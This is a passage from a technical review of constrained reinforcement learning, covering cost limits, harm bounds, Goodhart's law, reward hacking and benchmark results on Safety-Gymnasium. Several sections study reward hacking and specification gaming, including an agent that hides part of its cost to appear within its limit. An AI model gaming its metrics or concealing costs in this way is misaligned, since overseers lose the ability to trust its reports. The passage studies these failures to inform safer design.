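The theorem assumes that the limit binds. If a policy that maximizes reward without the constraint already meets the limit, the agent can't gain reward by increasing its cost. This happens in the two-route example with a limit of 150, and in the two CRAX tasks where PPO stayed under the limit without taking cost into account.

Fan and colleagues build a training method on their theorem. Part of each update raises the policy's expected cost when it is below the limit d and lowers it when it is above. In its ideal form, and under the stated regularity conditions, the method drives the cost to d. If the limit is slack, the method adds cost without increasing reward, so anyone using it should first check that the limit binds.

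Even when the best permitted policy uses the whole budget, the last part of the budget may add very little reward. Suppose the speed cap is half of a body's top speed, and 25 steps over the cap are allowed in an episode of 1,000. Compared with running at the cap throughout, 25 steps at full speed would add at most 2.5% to the distance covered, less whatever the body loses by speeding up and slowing down. The theorem still applies, but a learner that never exceeded the cap would lose almost nothing. That may be why Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that changing the budget made little difference on most of Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks. Their agent outperformed the alternatives on two of these tasks, Ant and Walker2d, with almost no cost. An agent can run right at the speed cap and still have a low cost on these tasks, because the indicator cost is zero at the cap.

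The policy class matters too. A robot that has to take the same route every time can only choose the slow one, which leaves its whole budget of 25 unused. Liu and colleagues suggest that their enlarged policy class is usually unnecessary, because in most environments the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set. However, connectedness only guarantees that some policy costs exactly d, while the proof needs averages of policies to be available. Suppose the best achievable reward is 10 at a cost of 5, falls to 8 at a cost of 25, and then rises to 20 at a cost of 100. These points could lie on one unbroken curve, yet with a limit of 25 and no mixing, the best permitted policy costs 5.

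Fan and colleagues show that the boundary result carries over to any class of policies that can achieve the exact constrained optimum, which a sufficiently expressive neural network might. Training may still stop at a local optimum well inside the limit, where no small change to the network increases reward. Using a little more of the budget helps only if changes that raise the cost also tend to raise reward. When they do, the gain is roughly proportional to the extra budget used. The theorem therefore describes the policy that training aims for. Whether actual learners reach that policy has to be tested, and Fan and colleagues did so on one simulated navigation task.

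When the limit is zero, the budget result holds trivially. Costs are usually zero or positive, so any policy that meets the limit has a cost of exactly zero, whether the robot passes right at the edge of the disc or stays a metre away. How close the robot goes then depends only on the geometry.

A zero limit also causes a problem for the Lagrangian method. The measured cost can never be below the limit, so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall, and one early run of accidents can leave the agent permanently overcautious. Moghimi and Ávila Pires have the same problem with their constraint on excess cost, which no policy can satisfy with room to spare. They add a small tolerance so the multiplier can fall once the agent behaves well. A designer who wants zero violations may therefore have to train against a limit slightly above zero.

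### When running to the limit is a mistake

An agent that operates right at the limit has correctly solved the problem the designer specified, in which everything inside the limit is acceptable and more reward is better. This behavior is a fault only if the limit is in the wrong place or if the robot or its surroundings are less predictable than training assumed.

Suppose the disc stands for a hole in the floor. A robot that follows the rim of the disc never falls in if the hole's true radius is 0.9, but falls in every time if it is 1.05. A less efficient robot that happened to pass 0.2 units from the disc would be safe in both cases. Such accidental margins can keep a badly measured limit from being noticed for a long time, but an optimizer removes them because they lengthen the path.

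Uncertainty has a similar effect even if the limit is exactly right. Suppose the hole has a radius of 1 and the robot's actual position is normally distributed around its intended path, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A robot that aims for the rim is then over the hole about half the time while it follows the arc. A margin of 0.1, or two standard deviations, reduces that to about 2% and makes the path 2.45% longer. The longer path is worth taking for almost any real machine, but an agent trained in a simulator without position errors had no reason to take it.

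A policy on the budget boundary is vulnerable in the same way. Its expected cost is exactly d, so any change that increases that cost will break the limit. Liu and colleagues used this fact to design attacks that corrupt an agent's observations.

Designers can build in a margin themselves. *Constrained Policy Optimization* adds to the cost function a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The cost then rises as the agent approaches an unsafe state, as well as when it enters one. The paper says this margin is meant to guard against approximations in the training algorithm, which is a narrower aim than guarding against a limit set in the wrong place.

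An agent can also learn to keep its distance if the simulator includes realistic errors and the cost limit is tight enough. Aiming at the rim then leads to breaches during training, and the best permitted policy may move outwards until its expected cost falls to d. It would still use its whole budget while staying some distance from the disc, but that distance would be right only for the errors in the simulator, and would be too small if the real robot's wheels slipped twice as far.

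## When keeping a proxy within its limit also limits harm

The best permitted policy tends to use its whole budget, so a designer needs to know how much harm a policy can cause when it does. That amount depends on how cost relates to harm at each step.

### A bound on harm

Let h_t be the harm to expect from step t, in whatever unit the designer would use to compare injuries, and let c_t be the cost of that step. Suppose there are two constants K and e, neither of them negative, such that whatever the robot does,

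h_t ≤ K c_t + e  at every step.

Multiplying by γ^t, adding up the steps and taking the average gives

E[Σ γ^t h_t] ≤ K E[Σ γ^t c_t] + e Σ γ^t
= K J_c(π) + e/(1 − γ) ≤ K d + e/(1 − γ).

The last inequality requires only that the policy meet the limit, so the bound holds for every permitted policy, including one that uses the whole budget.

K is the worst harm per unit of cost, and e is the most harm a step can do at no cost. Even a small e can make the second term larger than the first. With γ = 0.999 and a limit of 25, the first term is 25K and the second is 1,000e, so the second is larger whenever e is more than K/40.

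If harm has a maximum, some K and e always satisfy the condition, because one can set K to zero and e to that maximum. The bound is only useful when K d + e/(1 − γ) is an amount of harm the designer would accept, and the designer has to measure harm to find out. The bound doesn't require cost and harm to rise and fall together, so a cost that often penalizes harmless steps can still protect people, although the agent earns less reward.

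Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, gives a case where K is 1 and e is 0. A simulated cleaning robot has a sensor that cannot tell a clean cell from one with dirt under a rug. Osei's cost is 1 each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if the episode ends while it is still carrying dirt. Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's count has therefore either reached the bin or added 1 to the cost, so the total cost equals the number of pieces the sensor wrongly counts as cleaned. A hard cap on cost would cap that number in every episode. But the equality holds because Osei built the environment and could list both ways to cheat. The cap also doesn't guarantee any cleaning, since a robot that does nothing has a cost of zero.

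### How the constants grow

Unmeasured harms go into e. In the CRAX box-pushing task, where the block can pass through hazards without this counting toward the limit, e is the worst harm the block could do in one step. Lowering d does not reduce this harm and may increase it. For example, a tighter limit near people could send the crossing robot along a row of shelves, where knocking them over doesn't count toward the limit.

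An indicator cost makes K large because it counts every breach equally, so K has to cover the worst one. If contact can occur at anything from 0.2 to 2 metres per second, the fastest contact has 100 times the kinetic energy of the slowest. If injury increases with kinetic energy, K is the harm from one step of the fastest contact, and a cost limit of 25 permits 25 such steps.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, raise the related objection that total cost treats a few severe events like many mild ones. To assess safety during training, they propose a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, as a share of the episode's length. In their illustration, two paths past a forbidden region have similar total costs, but the longest unsafe run is eight steps on one and three on the other. The measure suits harms that build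 up, such as a burn, where the eighth step of contact does more damage than the first. It works poorly for collisions, because a violent impact may last a single step and would then get the lowest score above zero.

*E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the gap between cost and outcome. In its cost design problem, the designer looks for the cost function whose trained policy gets the highest score F(π), where F evaluates the policy on the actual aims of the task. This seems the right way to pose the question, but the paper's answer is less convincing. For the ordinary problem with a budget, F is the policy's reward if its total cost is within d and a large negative number otherwise, which again evaluates the cost function by cost. In the paper's system, a language model writes F from a description of the task, so F is a proxy too.

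### Crossing a zone at twice the speed

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A 50-kilogram robot has to cross a zone 2 metres wide, where people may step into its path. It incurs a cost of 1 for each 0.1-second time step it spends in the zone. Let p be the small chance of a collision in each step, and let the harm of a collision equal the robot's kinetic energy.

| Speed (m/s) | Cost of one crossing | Kinetic energy (joules) | Expected harm of one crossing |
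|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 6.25 | 250p |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 500p |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000p |

Doubling the speed halves the cost and quadruples the energy. If the cost limit is 10 and the robot always crosses at the same speed, only the most dangerous of these three crossings stays within the limit. Faster movement usually earns more reward too, so neither the reward nor the constraint would slow the robot down.

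The last column already accounts for the shorter time a faster robot spends in the zone. If the harm of a collision grows as v^k, where v is the speed, expected harm per crossing grows as v^(k−1), so faster crossings are worse whenever k is above 1. If people are standing still in the robot's path, moving faster doesn't reduce the chance of hitting them, and expected harm grows as v^k.

The harm bound holds in this example but doesn't help. For a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second, K is 100p and e is zero, so a limit of 10 guarantees that expected harm is at most 1,000p. The limit allows the fastest crossing, which does exactly that much harm, but forbids the crossing at 1 metre per second, which does half as much.

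The same cost function would be right for a hot or radioactive zone, where each step inside would do about the same damage to the robot and crossing quickly would be the right behavior. For collisions, a better cost would be the kinetic energy at each step in the zone. The total cost then doubles when the speed doubles, and K equals p at every speed. This cost still assumes that injury rises with kinetic energy, which only collision measurements can confirm.

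### Goodhart's law with a limit

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can only observe a metric M, and permits every state in which M is at or above some threshold. A cost limit does the same to policies, with M as minus the cost and G as minus the harm.

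*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when M equals G plus random error. Selecting for high M also selects for favourable errors, so G tends to be lower than M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected error. A constraint, however, uses the metric only to determine which policies are eligible, and training then selects among them for reward. If the cost understates the danger of speed and speed earns reward, this selection favours policies whose danger is understated, and a correction for random error will be too small.

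For an objective, the severity of this problem depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but when very large errors are common enough, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. A cost limit is less exposed to this problem because costs usually can't go below zero and a learner gains nothing by pushing them far under the limit.

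In *extremal* Goodhart, selection leads to conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship between M and G. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read low when the wind exceeds their design tolerance. A limit keeps the cost in a familiar range, but optimizing reward can push other quantities outside their familiar ranges. A designer who chose a half-metre circle after watching slow robots has no evidence about how much protection that distance gives at 3 metres per second.

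*Causal* Goodhart includes direct manipulation of the metric, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. A constraint offers no protection here, because an agent that hides some of its cost can incur more and still appear to be within the limit. In the earlier example with two routes and a limit of 25, a robot that could hide the whole cost of the crowded route would take it on every crossing. Its average reward would rise from 12.5 to 20 and its true average cost from 25 to 100.

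In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent's goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. They model such incentives by adding the regulator's metric to the agent's original goal. The Lagrangian method trains on a sum of the same form, reward minus λ times cost, so a binding limit can create the same incentives as a bounty.

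### Harms that the designer leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to things people value but leave out of an objective. It describes the world by L attributes, such as a robot's punctuality, its distance from people and the condition of the furniture. More of any attribute is better, but they all draw on shared resources, so at the limit of what is feasible, one can rise only if another falls. The robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes.

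Their first theorem shows that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. Their second theorem gives the condition under which optimizing the proxy eventually pushes people's overall utility below any given level. Roughly, every large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

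A constraint can stop a robot from sacrificing the attributes that the constraint covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot keeps *every* attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, and the proxy correctly values the others, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Safe reinforcement learning usually constrains only one or two attributes, and both theorems still apply to the rest. For example, keeping a minimum distance from people doesn't stop the robot from sacrificing the furniture. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.

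But their assumptions are strong for a physical robot. Reducing one attribute must always make room for more of another, but a robot gains nothing by scraping the furniture if that doesn't help it arrive sooner. The second theorem also requires an attribute that can fall very far, but a light, slow robot can do only limited damage. The result is best taken as a warning about cases where avoiding harm reduces the reward, as often happens when the robot has to slow down.

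Their other remedy is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals as the state of the world changes. In constrained reinforcement learning, this would mean revising the cost function after seeing what the trained policy does, whereas benchmarks fix it in advance.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

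J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′).

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

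Such harmless simplifications disappear once policies can vary continuously. Skalse and colleagues prove that in a finite problem, over all policies that choose actions based only on the current state, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The proof relies on both expected total rewards being linear in the occupancy measure, which describes how the robot spends its time. Unless the two functions point in the same direction, some small shift in that measure raises one total and lowers the other. The result also holds for the set of nearly optimal policies.

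For a finite list of policies, they show that interesting unhackable pairs do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. It also extends the impossibility result to errors in a model of how the world behaves, and gives a version that ignores ranking disagreements smaller than some tolerance. For long tasks, that version requires a very accurate model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a policy's return is at most 100. To rule out disagreements larger than 1, the version's simple rule requires the model's transition probabilities to be accurate to within about 0.0001.

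Expected cost and expected harm are also linear in the occupancy measure, so the theorem applies to them. Some change in behaviour therefore lowers the cost and raises the harm, as speeding up in the zone does, unless the cost ranks all policies exactly as harm does or one of the two is the same for every policy.

A cost that ranks some policies differently from harm can still be useful as a constraint, because a constraint depends only on whether a policy's cost is above or below the limit. If every policy with a cost under 10 does an acceptable amount of harm, it doesn't matter that cost and harm rank some of those policies differently. A cost that ranks all policies perfectly could still fail to protect anyone if the designer set the limit too high. Whether the limit keeps harm at an acceptable level is therefore a more relevant test than whether cost and harm rank policies the same way.

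A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues comes closer to what a constraint requires. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. For a cost limit, one could measure whether the best permitted policy does more harm than current practice, such as a human driver or an older controller.

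### Constraint or objective

Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning as one possible alternative to maximizing a reward. The main argument for putting a proxy in a constraint is that training then optimizes the proxy less. Training improves an objective as far as it can, but lowers a cost only until it reaches the limit.

There is good evidence that stopping optimization early can help. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized proxy rewards in many small simulated problems and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Knowing how far the proxy could diverge from the true reward let them stop in time to prevent every such fall, but stopping early gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the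 turning point in advance for general-purpose AI, and concludes that optimization itself needs a principled limit.

Moskovitz and colleagues moved a proxy from the objective to a constraint when training language models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes its own version of their method. This version first maximizes a learned score without a constraint, then compares the results with a more trusted "gold" score to find where the learned score stops being reliable. It repeats this several times to choose a conservative stopping point. Training then aims for that level of the learned score, and the remaining objective is based on the model's divergence from a reference model. Choosing the limit therefore required the gold score, and the main benchmarks have no equivalent for their safety costs.

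Whether a limit on the proxy also limits harm depends partly on what the learner is still maximizing. Staying close to a reference model is a fairly mild aim, but in a CMDP the remaining objective is the task reward, which may favour speed or force. Karwowski and colleagues' geometry, in which the achievable occupancy measures form a flat-sided shape, helps to show the effect of pursuing such an objective. A learner moves through the shape in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a side, then slides along that side, where the true reward may start to fall.

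A cost limit adds one more flat side, the budget boundary. Write reward, cost and harm as vectors r, c and h, using only directions in which the occupancy measure can change. Then split harm into h = αc + u, where αc is the part that varies with cost and u is perpendicular to c. Sliding along the budget boundary means moving in the direction r − (r·c / c·c)c, which leaves cost unchanged. Harm changes at the rate

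h·r − (r·c)(h·c)/(c·c) = u·r.

Once the budget is used up, the constraint keeps further training from raising the cost. But training still raises harm whenever u·r is positive, that is, whenever the harm that the cost doesn't measure increases with reward.

The argument weakens further when the limit is tight. The Lagrangian method then raises λ, so the agent gains more by exploiting errors in the cost function. When λ is large enough, the cost is in effect the main objective. A loose limit avoids this but permits more of the harm that the cost does measure.

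A more capable learner makes all of these gaps more dangerous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective over outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour is safe. In their example, an untrained humanoid robot just falls over. Their conditions describe environments much more complex than a benchmark arena, but the same concern applies to smaller-scale tests. A weak learner may avoid harm only because it never finds the fast crossing, so its good record is weak evidence of how a stronger learner will behave under the same cost function and limit.

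## How close trained policies run to the limit in simulation

The boundary theorem describes the best permitted policy, but a trained neural network may end up well inside the limit or over it. Ji and colleagues ran 16 algorithms on 54 simulated tasks and published final costs as multiples of the usual limit of 25. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, so a multiple of 1 means an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

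### Final costs in Safety-Gymnasium

Results vary widely, even between two simple tasks. The Ant velocity task caps the speed of a running robot, and in PointGoal1 a small robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. PPO is again the learner that ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian apply the Lagrangian method to PPO and TRPO, an older algorithm that restricts how much each update can change the policy. CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, estimates how each small update will affect cost and picks one that should stay within the limit.

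| Task | Algorithm | Cost as a multiple of the limit | Unsafe steps per episode | Reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | PPO | 38.33 | 958 | 100% |
| Ant velocity | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.22 | 5.5 | 54% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO | 1.93 | 48 | 100% |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.91 | 23 | 72% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 1.10 | 27 | 78% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.50 | 38 | 47% |

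On Ant, PPO exceeded the speed cap for almost all of a 1,000-step episode, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it for five or six steps. PPO-Lagrangian therefore stayed well within its violation budget, but it probably ran very close to the speed cap. Under the half-speed rule, an agent that ran at the cap throughout would earn roughly half of PPO's reward. PPO-Lagrangian earned 54%, and six of the other seven constrained algorithms earned between 51% and 55% while using anywhere from 15% to 94% of the budget. They seem to have learned to run at about the cap, and the number of steps they spent above it made almost no difference to their reward.

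PointGoal1 is harder to interpret. PPO-Lagrangian spent about 15 more steps per episode in hazards than TRPO-Lagrangian did, yet earned a third less reward. If it had been trading safety margin for reward, it should have earned more, so the extra steps in hazards look like a result of poor training rather than of staying close to the limit.

The wider set of results is just as scattered. On the six velocity tasks, constrained algorithms finished with costs within the limit in 44 of 48 results, and below half the limit in 21. On 20 navigation tasks, they finished over the limit in 87 of 160 results. Across all these tasks, only about one result in eight was within 10% of the limit on either side.

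How close a policy ends to the limit also depends on which implementation of the algorithm is used. Ji and colleagues compared their versions of some algorithms with other people's. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian ended at 1.50 times the limit in their code and 0.77 times in the code released with Safety Gym. CPO ended at 1.10 times the limit in their code and at about 2 times in two other versions. A single table is therefore not enough to show that one algorithm runs over the limit and another stays inside it.

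### Why costs end up on both sides

One cause is that the weight λ in the Lagrangian method reacts late. It rises throughout a violation and peaks as the cost returns to the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost lower. By the time λ is low enough for the policy to use its budget again, the cost may be about to exceed the limit again. Training can stop at any point in this cycle.

Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training far above or far below the limit than CPO did. Adding the damping terms of Stooke and colleagues reduced the time far above it. A penalty weight that adjusts quickly produces large swings, while one that adjusts slowly takes a long time to correct a violation.

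Noisy cost estimates add to the scatter. A typical training update uses 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average of 20 episodes has a standard error of about 6.7. A policy whose true cost is exactly at the limit of 25 will then often appear well above or below it, and the weight will respond to the error. With ten test episodes, the standard error is about 9.5, and a policy exactly at the limit would score outside the range from 0.6 to 1.4 times the limit about a third of the time. Averaging over several training runs narrows this range, but some of the differences in the table could still be due to chance.

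Episode costs vary more when layouts are random. In a navigation task, hazards may lie across the robot's route in one episode but not in the next, whereas a velocity task is almost the same every time. Ji and colleagues found pronounced swings in the navigation tasks and much closer agreement between algorithms in the velocity tasks.

### Averages near the limit

Results differ when they are averaged over more of the training. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) trained 12 algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks and averaged results over the last 100 of 500 rounds of training, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters. With a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 24.3 on Ant and 22.0 on PointGoal, where CPO averaged 26.9.

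On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian used 22% of its budget in one study and reached a reward of 3,222. In the other, it used 97% and reached 3,134. Using more of the budget did not come with a higher reward, which supports the earlier argument that the last part of the budget adds very little reward under a speed cap.

The way λ adjusts also helps to explain why these averages are so close to 25. In its simplest form, each round changes the weight by η(J_c − d), where η is a small step size. If the weight never reaches zero, adding up K rounds gives

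average of (J_c − d) = (λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK).

With η = 0.035 and 100 rounds, a change of 1 in the weight means the average cost was only 0.29 away from the limit of 25. The average could be that close even if individual policies during training had costs of 10 and 40, so it shows that the limit is holding cost down but not that any particular policy runs close to it.

The violations along the way were frequent. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian was over the limit in about 112 rounds, and took an average of 7.1 rounds to get back under it. Belouadah and colleagues propose a correction that acts only during a violation. It replaces λ with

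λ + α · max(0, g) / (‖∇g‖² + ε),

where g is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, ∇g describes how strongly cost responds to changes in the network, α sets the strength of the correction and ε prevents division by zero. The correction takes effect at once instead of waiting for λ to build up, and it is smaller where a slight change in the network would alter the cost a lot. It cut the number of rounds over the limit to about 66 and the average recovery time to 3.1 rounds. On Ant it shortened recovery from 14.0 rounds to 5.2 but left the number of rounds over the limit almost unchanged.

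Using the budget also doesn't guarantee a good policy. On PointGoal, two algorithms had costs close to the budget, but the new method earned nearly four times the reward. It had a cost of 23.7 and a reward of 23.8, while the algorithm with Stooke and colleagues' damping terms had a cost of 25.1 and a reward of 6.4.

### Treating distance from the limit as waste

Fan and colleagues built their method to remove unused budget. It relies on two gradients, which are the directions of change in the network's parameters that raise reward and cost fastest. Call them g_r and g_c. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, each update follows the direction

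[g_r − (g_r·g_c / g_c·g_c) g_c] − η (Ĵ_c − d) g_c/‖g_c‖.

The part in square brackets is the reward gradient with its cost-changing component removed, so to a first approximation it improves reward without changing cost. The remaining term moves the cost towards the limit d, and its sign depends on whether the estimated cost Ĵ_c is above or below d.

For example, suppose g_c is (1, 0), g_r is (2, 1), η is 0.1 and the limit is 25. A policy with a cost of 15 gets the update (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1). Reward then rises at a rate of 3, compared with 1 for the (0, 1) part alone, which leaves cost unchanged. But if g_r were (−2, 1), so that more cost meant less reward, the update would still be (1, 1), and reward would fall at a rate of 1 while cost rose. The update pushes cost towards the limit whether or not the extra cost increases reward at that point.

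Fan and colleagues tested the method on PointGoal1 against CRPO and ESPO. CRPO switches between raising reward and cutting cost, depending on whether the policy is within the limit, and ESPO combines the reward and cost gradients. The new method, which is designed to stay near the limit, did so and earned the highest reward, while both baselines settled well below the limit. That gap may explain the baselines' lower reward, but the algorithms differ in other ways and this was a single task. The experiment does show that constrained learners don't always end up near the limit.

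The main measure in this experiment is |Ĉ − d|, the distance between the measured cost and the limit, where smaller is better. With a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 5 scores 20 and one with a cost of 30 scores 5, so the policy that breaks the limit does better on this measure. Fan and colleagues report cost and reward alongside the distance and warn that it is not a general substitute for lost reward. The measure makes sense only if the limit is in the right place. For a designer who isn't sure where harm begins, the 20 steps left unused by the policy with a cost of 5 are a safety margin, and this method is designed to use them.

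### Aiming for zero cost

If any unsafe step could be catastrophic, a budget of 25 makes little sense. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a positive limit confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting, and they aim for zero violations. CPO can also run with a limit of zero, but when no small update can bring the cost to zero, it lowers cost without regard to reward. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share, normally 75%, of the largest cost reduction available from a small change to the policy. If the cost is 40 and the best small change would bring it to 36, the update must bring it to 37 or lower and can use the remaining freedom to improve reward.

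On the hardest version of the Point Goal task, 68% of the trained policies' episodes had no violation, and the mean cost across all episodes was 18. The other 32% must therefore have had an average cost of about 56, more than twice the customary limit of 25. The policies would still count as safe, because that limit applies to the average over all episodes.

CPO did better on this task by the same measure, with 86% of episodes free of violations, but its average reward was negative. In videos of the similar Car Goal task, CPO's robot tended to avoid the area containing the goals and hazards, which could produce such a result. In easier tasks, Wagner and colleagues came close to their aim with a method that avoided violations in 99% of episodes in Car Circle and almost all episodes in the Hopper velocity task.

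Wagner and colleagues also gave four of the older algorithms a limit of 15 instead of zero. The share of CPO's episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1% in the Swimmer velocity task and from 99% to 54% in Car Circle. This is some of the clearest evidence that learners violate constraints when the limit allows it. Wagner and colleagues say that on the easier tasks the older algorithms became less safe without substantially better reward, but CPO's average reward in Car Circle rose from 0.96 to 8.3, even with every episode that contained a violation counted as zero. The looser limit didn't always reduce safety, since TRPO-Lagrangian's share of episodes without a violation hardly changed on Point Goal.

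Wagner and colleagues attribute the violations that remain under a zero limit to sparse costs and noisy gradients. In the navigation tasks, cost stays at zero until the robot touches a hazard, so the learner gets no signal from near misses. They also saw policies in Car Circle reach almost zero cost and then temporarily violate the constraint again, because the update rule doesn't measure how far a safe policy is from unsafe states. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

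### Unsafe steps in a row

Eckel and colleagues measure consecutive unsafe steps by taking the worst episode in each batch and averaging over the worst tenth of batches, separately for each third of training. This measure describes the agent's behavior during training, not the behavior of its final policy.

Two algorithms were compared on Safety-Gymnasium's PointCircle task: SAC-Lagrangian, which applies the Lagrangian method to the standard algorithm SAC, and WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes. Over all of training, 33% of SAC-Lagrangian's steps were unsafe, compared with 18% of WCSAC's. But in the last third of training, the longest unbroken runs of unsafe steps averaged 21% of an episode for SAC-Lagrangian and 64% for WCSAC. If harm builds up with continuous exposure, WCSAC's training was more dangerous, despite having fewer unsafe steps.

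Comparisons between other algorithms are less fair because TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 10 or 20 episodes in each batch, while the others collected one. The worst of 20 episodes will usually be worse than a single episode, even if the policies are equally safe.

Eckel and colleagues also built a small test environment, Circle2D, where reward increases towards the centre of a forbidden disc. The agent starts on the right, and the best permitted position is in a corridor that cuts into the disc from the left. In three of the four versions, TRPO-Lagrangian went straight through the disc. Its final policies had a cost of about 9 against a limit of 5, yet it had the shortest unsafe runs late in training, at about 0.19 of an episode. A single 9-step crossing in a 50-step episode would give about that figure. Run length and total cost are both lower when the crossing is quick.

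In one of these versions, an algorithm called SAC-LB learned to follow the edge of the disc round towards the corridor. It came closest to the best path, with an average cost of 0.5. Although it stayed close to the state boundary, it left most of its budget unused, so it would have looked cautious if judged by cost alone.

None of these experiments measured harm separately from cost. On PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian stays within the limit with 23 unsafe steps and CPO exceeds it with 27, but the hazards have no physical effects, so there is no injury or damage to compare. On Ant, a low cost means that the body rarely exceeded the speed cap, but the experiments didn't test what would happen if it ran into someone at that speed. A benchmark could record a second quantity that training doesn't use, such as the force of each contact, and test whether policies with lower costs also do less damage.

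### Safety filters at the edge

A safety filter tries to prevent each crossing of the state boundary, which can leave the robot sitting right beside it. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, study a common type. It uses a function h(x) that is positive where the robot may go and zero at the edge. For a robot whose command u is simply its velocity, the filter picks the velocity closest to the proposed one that satisfies

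∇h(x)·u + α h(x) ≥ 0.

Near a flat wall, h can be the distance to the wall, and the condition limits the approach speed to α times that distance. With α = 5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second from a metre away and up to 5 centimetres per second from a centimetre away. If the policy keeps pushing towards the wall, the robot goes from a metre to a centimetre in about 0.9 seconds, then continues to approach ever more slowly. The filter leaves no margin unless the designer builds one into h.

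*Chattering* is rapid switching at the edge. A crude filter can cause it by reversing the robot whenever it reaches the edge, because the policy drives the robot forward again as soon as the filter stops intervening. The smoother condition above avoids this in continuous time, but a real controller acts at intervals. If it acts every Δt seconds and the policy keeps pushing, each step multiplies the robot's distance to the edge by 1 − αΔt. When αΔt is between 1 and 2, this factor is negative and the robot crosses the edge at every step, by less each time. Above 2, the jumps grow. A shorter interval or a smaller α fixes the problem, although a smaller α also makes the robot start slowing farther from the edge. Chen and colleagues start with α = 5 and an interval of 0.02 seconds, which gives a factor of 0.9 and no chattering.

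A filter can also bring the robot to a permanent stop. Suppose the goal is at the origin, a forbidden disc of radius 1 is centred 3 units to the right, and the robot is on the disc's far edge, 4 units from the goal. The original controller steers it straight left, into the disc. The filter removes all of that motion, so the robot stays where it is, with a cost of zero, and never reaches the goal.

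The practical effect depends on what happens after a small sideways slip. If the controller pulls equally hard sideways and forward, the slip grows and the robot slides around the disc to the goal. In this example, if the sideways pull is more than four times as strong as the forward pull, the robot slides back to the stopping point, and robots that start in many different places can get stuck there.

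As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose tuning the controller and the filter together. They simulate the filtered robot from many starting points, penalize its distance from the goal, and adjust the controller's pull, α, and the filter's weighting of different directions. They require that the controller still reach the goal without the filter. In a test with five elliptical obstacles in a walled area, the original design had three stopping points that attracted nearby robots. After tuning, the remaining stopping points no longer attracted robots, and every simulated run reached the goal without leaving the safe area.

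With a single round obstacle and a simple linear controller like the one tested, at least one stopping point is unavoidable. At best there is only one, and any small disturbance frees the robot from it. The tests used points moving in a plane, not neural-network policies, so they don't show how often a learned policy would get stuck. But the robot stops because the filter removes motion towards the obstacle, so a learned policy that heads straight for an obstacle could stall in the same way.

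## What happens when sensors or machines differ from training

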